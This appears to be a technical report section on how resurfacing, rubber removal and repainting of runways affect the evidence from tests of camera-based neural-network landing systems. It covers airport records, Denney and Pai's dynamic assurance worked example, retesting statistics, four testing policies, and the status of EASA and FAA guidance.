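An asphalt overlay on an old concrete runway may be the largest change in appearance that leaves the runway inside the ODD. Test results from the old concrete still show how the system performs around the local terrain, buildings and nearby runways, but almost nothing about how it performs on the new pavement. Results from other asphalt runways with similar surroundings are probably better evidence of how well it will detect the resurfaced runway.

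The effect may also differ between stages of the approach, because the overlay makes white markings stand out more but can make the runway as a whole blend into green grass. An engineer could find that the old result underestimates the model's performance at 500 m and overestimates it at 5,000 m, a difference that a single judgment of whether the model is "still valid" would hide.

### Rubber removal and a return to an earlier state

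Cleaning can return a runway to a condition that testers have already covered. Suppose they collected images in October, just after rubber removal. By February, rubber has darkened the touchdown zone, and the October result is weaker evidence of how the model performs there. When the crew cleans the runway in April, the surface looks much as it did in October, and the result becomes more relevant again. The age of a test is therefore a poor guide to its value. An 18-month-old result from a clean runway may be better evidence for a freshly cleaned runway than a month-old result from a dark one.

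Cleaning never restores the earlier appearance exactly, because the pavement has aged and the water jets may have worn the paint. The order of events also matters. If the testers had collected their images in February, the April cleaning would have produced a surface on which they had never tested the model, even though most people would consider the change an improvement.

Testing at both ends of the cycle, with the most and the least rubber, may not show how a network performs in between. Its performance there should lie between the two results if errors grow steadily with the amount of rubber, but a half-cleaned runway can have a sharp edge between pale and dark pavement that neither extreme has. A network that works on both the clean runway and the fully blackened one could still mistake that edge for a line.

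## Deciding when to test again at the same airport

To decide whether to repeat a test, an engineer needs to know whether the runway's surface has changed, whether its new state lies outside the conditions already tested, and whether the system now performs worse. Airport records can help answer the first question, but the other two require detailed test reports and measurements from real landings.

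### What airports record and publish

In the United States, airports certified for airline service must inspect their runways daily and keep the inspection records for at least a year. Inspectors look for defects, such as loose stones, failed lights and hard-to-read markings. They may have no reason to mention fresh black asphalt with sharp white lines, because it is not a defect.

Airports that accept federal grants for pavement must also keep records of detailed pavement inspections and repairs. Many use the Pavement Condition Index, a score from 0 to 100 based on cracks, ruts, patches and other damage. An overlay is easy to spot because it raises the score to about 100, but repainting and rubber removal don't change the score.

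Notices to pilots cover temporary hazards and closures. If a crew repaints a runway overnight, the notice may give only the hours of closure, and it expires when the runway reopens, just as aircraft start to use the new surface. A complete set of fresh markings doesn't need its own notice, although substandard temporary markings do.

Official aeronautical publications, which countries update on a shared 28-day cycle, list each runway's length, width, threshold coordinates and pavement material. A narrowed runway or a new runway number should appear there, but new asphalt laid over old asphalt may not change any entry.

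| Change | Where an outsider could learn of it | What would probably remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Repainting | Closure notice, if it gives the reason | Brightness, new borders, exact position of the lines |
| Rubber removal | Closure notice, if it gives the reason | Method, area cleaned, remaining stain |
| Asphalt overlay | Closure notices, pavement records | Colour, dates of grooving and permanent painting |
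| Asphalt over concrete | The same, plus the published pavement material | The same |
| Fading, greying, rubber build-up | Inspection records, once an inspector reports a defect | Everything before that point |

Inspection and pavement records normally stay with the airport, so an airline or a system maker would have to ask for them. The airport could supply most of the missing information by sending a photograph and a short message giving the date, the type of work, the area affected and whether any line moved. It knows most of this before the work starts.

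### Comparing the new surface with the tested ones

To decide whether new asphalt laid in June calls for another test, an engineer needs to know which surfaces the earlier tests covered. If the test report lists only "asphalt, dry, daylight", the engineer can't tell whether one-week-old asphalt without grooves is new to the system. The report would need to give the pavement's material and age, the date of the last repainting, any borders or grooves, and the amount of rubber on the surface.

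Lighting experiments give an idea of how much an untested condition can matter. Paul and colleagues report results for small centreline-following networks, each trained on simulated images from one kind of light. The network trained on afternoon images had a squared error, combining position and heading, of 3.3 in the afternoon, 3.9 in the morning and 68.9 at night. The software had already shifted every image to the same average brightness, so correcting for overall darkness was not enough.

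That network's training included neither morning nor night images, but only night seriously hurt its performance. Fresh asphalt could likewise be harmless or very damaging to a network that has never been trained on it. Comparing records can identify an untested surface, but measuring its effect on performance requires a test.

### Denney and Pai's dynamic assurance

One way to track performance is to keep revising the estimated risk while the system is in use. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes a method for this, and uses "dynamic assurance" to mean continued, justified confidence that a system's risk still matches the level the regulator approved.

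In their example, an aircraft taxis along a wet runway at dusk at 25 knots, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline. If the markings are invisible or obscured, the aircraft could stray further from the centreline than allowed and eventually run off the side of the runway. Several barriers are meant to prevent this, including emergency braking and one that disconnects the network when the aircraft deviates too far. A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works.

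Denney and Pai attach safety indicators to the events and barriers in this chain. An indicator has three parts:

- a metric, such as the number of times the aircraft leaves the side of the runway
- a threshold, such as one
- an exposure, such as one million taxi operations

If wet runways at dusk account for 10% of operations, the exposure for that scenario is reduced to 100,000 operations. This reduction is generous, because one accident per 100,000 of those operations would use up the whole allowance of one per million operations overall. A real allocation would have to leave some of the allowance for the other 90%.

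Accidents are too rare to give early warning, so barriers need their own indicators. Denney and Pai set a threshold of two failures in ten operations for the barrier that disconnects the network.

### One update, step by step

Before the system enters service in the example, the disconnecting barrier works in 24 of 32 flight tests, giving an estimated integrity of 0.75. Denney and Pai represent this knowledge with a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible value of the integrity is. The distribution is convenient because new results simply add to the old counts. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures in testing, and $y$ successes and $x$ failures in operation, the estimate is

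$$\frac{s + y}{s + f + y + x}.$$

The operator then lets the network stay connected through larger deviations, to get aircraft off the runway sooner. In ten operations the barrier fails four times by the original definition, which Denney and Pai deliberately keep. The new estimate is

$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} = \frac{30}{42} \approx 0.71.$$

They also update the chance that the markings are obscured. The estimate from earlier data was 10 in 200, or 0.05. Counting the four failures in ten more operations as cases of obscured markings raises it to 14 in 210, or 0.067.

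With both changes, the estimated probability of leaving the runway rises from $1.60 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.39 \times 10^{-5}$. Denney and Pai divide the new value by the approved one to get a risk ratio, here 1.49. Obscured markings are 1.33 times as likely as before and the barrier fails 1.14 times as often, which together would multiply the probability by 1.52. The total rises slightly less because the probability of another cause, a controller malfunction, hasn't changed.

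Four failures exceed the threshold of two, and the risk ratio is well above 1. But the risk stays in the same official category, so Denney and Pai suggest that the change may be acceptable. When the operator also relaxes emergency braking, the probability reaches about $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$, which is roughly 15 times the approved value and exceeds the target even if no accident has happened.

Ten operations are too few to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time would fail at least four times in about 22% of ten-operation periods. It would exceed the threshold of two failures, raising a false alarm, in about 47% of them.

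The two updates also treat the six other operations inconsistently. The barrier update counts them as successes, which implies that the markings were obscured and the barrier worked, while the markings update counts them as operations with visible markings, when the barrier was not needed. The risk ratio would be roughly 2.1 if the markings were obscured all ten times, and roughly 1.7 if they were obscured only four times. Anyone using the method needs to record how often a barrier was needed, as well as how often it failed.

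### A runway that reopens with new asphalt

Denney and Pai distinguish changes in how operators use the system, such as the one in their example, from changes in the environment. Resurfacing is a change in the environment, which they would handle by updating the probability of events such as obscured markings. New paint makes obscured markings less likely, but a network could still mistake a fresh side stripe or a ghost marking for the centreline. Neither of the two causes in their example covers this, so an engineer would have to add such an event to the probability model before using data to update its probability.

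Combining old and new test results can also hide a rise in the failure rate. Suppose a landing system failed on 10 of 1,000 approaches before the overlay and on 2 of its first 20 afterwards. The combined rate is 12 failures in 1,020 approaches, or 1.2%, barely above the earlier 1.0%. On the new surface alone, the rate is 10%. If the true rate were still 1%, two or more failures in 20 approaches would happen less than 2% of the time, so there is strong reason to suspect that the system fails more often on the new surface.

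The engineer could give old approaches less weight. If the 1,000 old approaches count as only 20, the estimate becomes 2.2 failures in 40, or 5.5%. But to choose the weight, the engineer has to decide how relevant the old surface still is, which was the original question.

A trend line has a similar weakness. Denney and Pai suggest fitting one to successive risk ratios to detect a slow increase in risk, which works for gradual changes such as fading paint. But if the ratio is 1 for eleven months and jumps to 3 in the twelfth, a straight line fitted to all twelve values reaches only about 1.6 at the end. The series should restart on the day the surface changes.

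Starting again leaves very little data. Suppose the runway has 60 landings a day and 5% of the aircraft use the system, which makes three relevant landings a day. The table shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be, at 95% confidence, if every landing so far has succeeded.

| Time since reopening | Landings with the system | Largest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first landing | 0 | 100% |
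| One day | 3 | 63% |
| One week | 21 | 13% |
| 30 days | 90 | 3.3% |
| 100 days | 300 | 1.0% |

After about a month, the crew may cut grooves and apply the permanent paint, so the 100-day figure would cover several surfaces. Demonstrating a rate of one accident per million landings this way would take about three million accident-free landings, or about 2,700 years at three landings a day.

Position errors can reveal a change in performance much sooner than failures can. Suppose the average sideways error of each landing has a standard deviation of 0.5 m across landings, and the long-run average on the old surface is well known. If the new surface shifts that long-run average by 0.5 m, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting the shift after eight landings. At three landings a day, that takes less than three days.

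Pilots can fly those eight landings themselves while the system runs without controlling the aircraft. Engineers then compare its output with an accurate record of the aircraft's position. This provides some evidence before the first automatic landing, although eight landings are too few to rule out rare failures.

### Four policies

Flying time is a rough measure of a test's cost, since prices vary too much for a useful comparison. Daedalean's data-collection flights took about nine minutes per approach, so a test of ten approaches would take about an hour and a half, plus the trip to the airport.

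A hypothetical system serves 500 runways. Each runway has two rubber removals and one repainting a year, plus an overlay every 14 years that needs three tests as the new surface develops. If engineers tested after every event, they would run about 3.2 tests per runway per year.

| Policy | Flying time for 500 runways | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test after every listed maintenance event | 2,400 hours a year | Gradual change and unlisted work |
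| Test once a year | 750 hours a year | Up to a year on a changed surface |
| Watch performance in service | No extra flights | Problems on the first landings |
| Test 299 surface conditions once | 450 hours in total | Rare surfaces and later changes |

**Testing after every listed event** focuses effort on surfaces that have just changed. Engineers can also fly a matching test the day before the work, and they don't have to infer from fleet data which runway might have a problem.

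But the policy depends on a complete list, and public notices don't provide one. Most of the flying time also goes to routine jobs. Rubber removal and repainting account for about 94% of the tests in this example, although repainting in the old positions will often make the system's task easier. A runway where nobody does any work, however, could fade for years without triggering a test.

**Testing at fixed intervals** needs no information from the airport, and it eventually accounts for gradual changes. Aviation authorities already use aircraft to inspect radio landing aids at set intervals, with extra inspections after some kinds of work, so the approach would be familiar.

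The main weakness of an annual test is delay. If maintenance dates are spread evenly through the year, the test comes an average of six months after the surface changes. It can also fall at the same point in the maintenance cycle every year. If an airport removes rubber every October and tests every November, for example, it will always test on a recently cleaned runway and never on the runway at its darkest, just before cleaning.

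**Watching performance in service** evaluates the model on the real surface in real light, and can reveal unrecorded changes. It works better on busy runways, which supply more evidence each day. It is probably the best of the four policies for fading paint, which changes slowly enough for evidence to build up.

It needs an independent measure of the aircraft's position, such as accurate satellite navigation or a radio landing aid. These aids may be missing where a camera is most useful. Comparing cameras with each other is not a full substitute, because their networks can all make the same mistake. In the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues describe, the flight management system must announce a failure when the outputs from all three cameras disagree for ten consecutive cycles. A mistake shared by all three networks would not trigger that announcement.

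**Testing a wide range of surfaces once** could bring the most benefit for the effort, because the results also apply to airports the system has not yet visited. In the lighting experiment, a network trained on all four kinds of light had errors of 2.7 to 3.7 in daylight, close to those of the specialist networks. At night its error was 15.7, compared with 21.6 for the network trained only on night images. Varied training can therefore help without much loss of accuracy in familiar conditions, although changes in lighting are only a rough proxy for changes in pavement.

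As in the earlier calculation, testing 299 surfaces without a failure would put the share of problem surfaces below about 1%. But a random sample of that size would include only about two overlays less than a month old, so engineers would need to seek those out. Among 500 runways, about three get a new overlay each month, so collecting 30 would take ten months.

The surface tests must rely on a sample because there are far too many possible camera images to test them all. Some other aviation systems can be tested on every possible input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) checked collision-avoidance networks at every point on a grid of possible inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. A lookup table then replaced every wrong answer with the correct one.

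The policies can also be combined. A broad test before approval could identify the surfaces on which the model performs poorly. After an overlay, a moved line or the first use of black borders, the model would then run in the background during pilot-flown landings. Routine cleaning would trigger the same runs only if the broad test had shown that rubber affects the model's performance. In-service measurements would cover gradual change. This takes far less work than testing after every event, but someone still has to tell the engineers about overlays and repainting.

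### What European and American guidance asks

Authorities ask for representative data and for monitoring after approval, but much of the guidance is still in draft. The European dates in the table come from three sources: EASA (2026), a paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency for a conference in September; the agency's call for comments on its concept paper; and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

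| Document | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance that adds advanced automation to earlier issues | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| EASA's proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending on 10 September |
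| ARP6983/ED-324, from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE | Development process for aviation products that use machine learning | Probably still unpublished in August 2026 |
| FAA Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance | Plan for the FAA's future work | Published in 2024; not a regulation |

There is little evidence on ARP6983/ED-324. Christensen and colleagues refer to the standard by its earlier designation, AS6983, and call it "forthcoming", but they do so while describing older research.

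Draft guidance can still affect certification projects. EASA has already applied its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product. General rules will take longer. NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act, and *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that the Act's rules for AI safety components in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028.

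In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected their data and whether it is representative. It also suggests asking how they will detect worse performance and "data drift", a change over time in the data the system receives. A runway that turns black overnight would fit that description, but the paper refers more generally to changes in operating context and does not mention runway surfaces.

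Christensen and colleagues say the concept paper also calls for evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain, including unusual cases. An authority could use this to ask for tests on fresh overlays and worn paint. Whether it does may depend on how broadly the applicant defined the domain.

Which European guidance applies also depends on how much automation the system has. NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people or works with them. The version of the runway alignment system without human override counts as advanced automation, so it would fall outside the NPA, and the proposed concept paper would be the closest guidance.

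The FAA's roadmap separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning. A typical landing network is the first kind. But the distinction is about changes to the software, and a runway can change while the software stays the same.

Paul and colleagues come closer to addressing the problem in their report, which the FAA sponsored but which is not FAA policy. They require training data to cover all known variations that can affect the network under foreseeable operating conditions. Pavement colour and paint wear would qualify if engineers recognised them as variations of this kind. But when they describe how a network's input can change over time, their examples are sensor updates, recalibration and new processors, not changes to the runway. Their method also applies mainly at the design stage, before the system has been exposed to any later surface.

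They would have customers, engineers and regulators agree on the foreseeable conditions, but they don't mention airports, which decide when the surface changes. European rulemaking could bring airports in. EASA includes the aerodromes regulation among the rules its AI work may affect, and a second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual parts of aviation. The adapted requirements could oblige airports to report resurfacing and repainting to the makers of camera-based landing systems.
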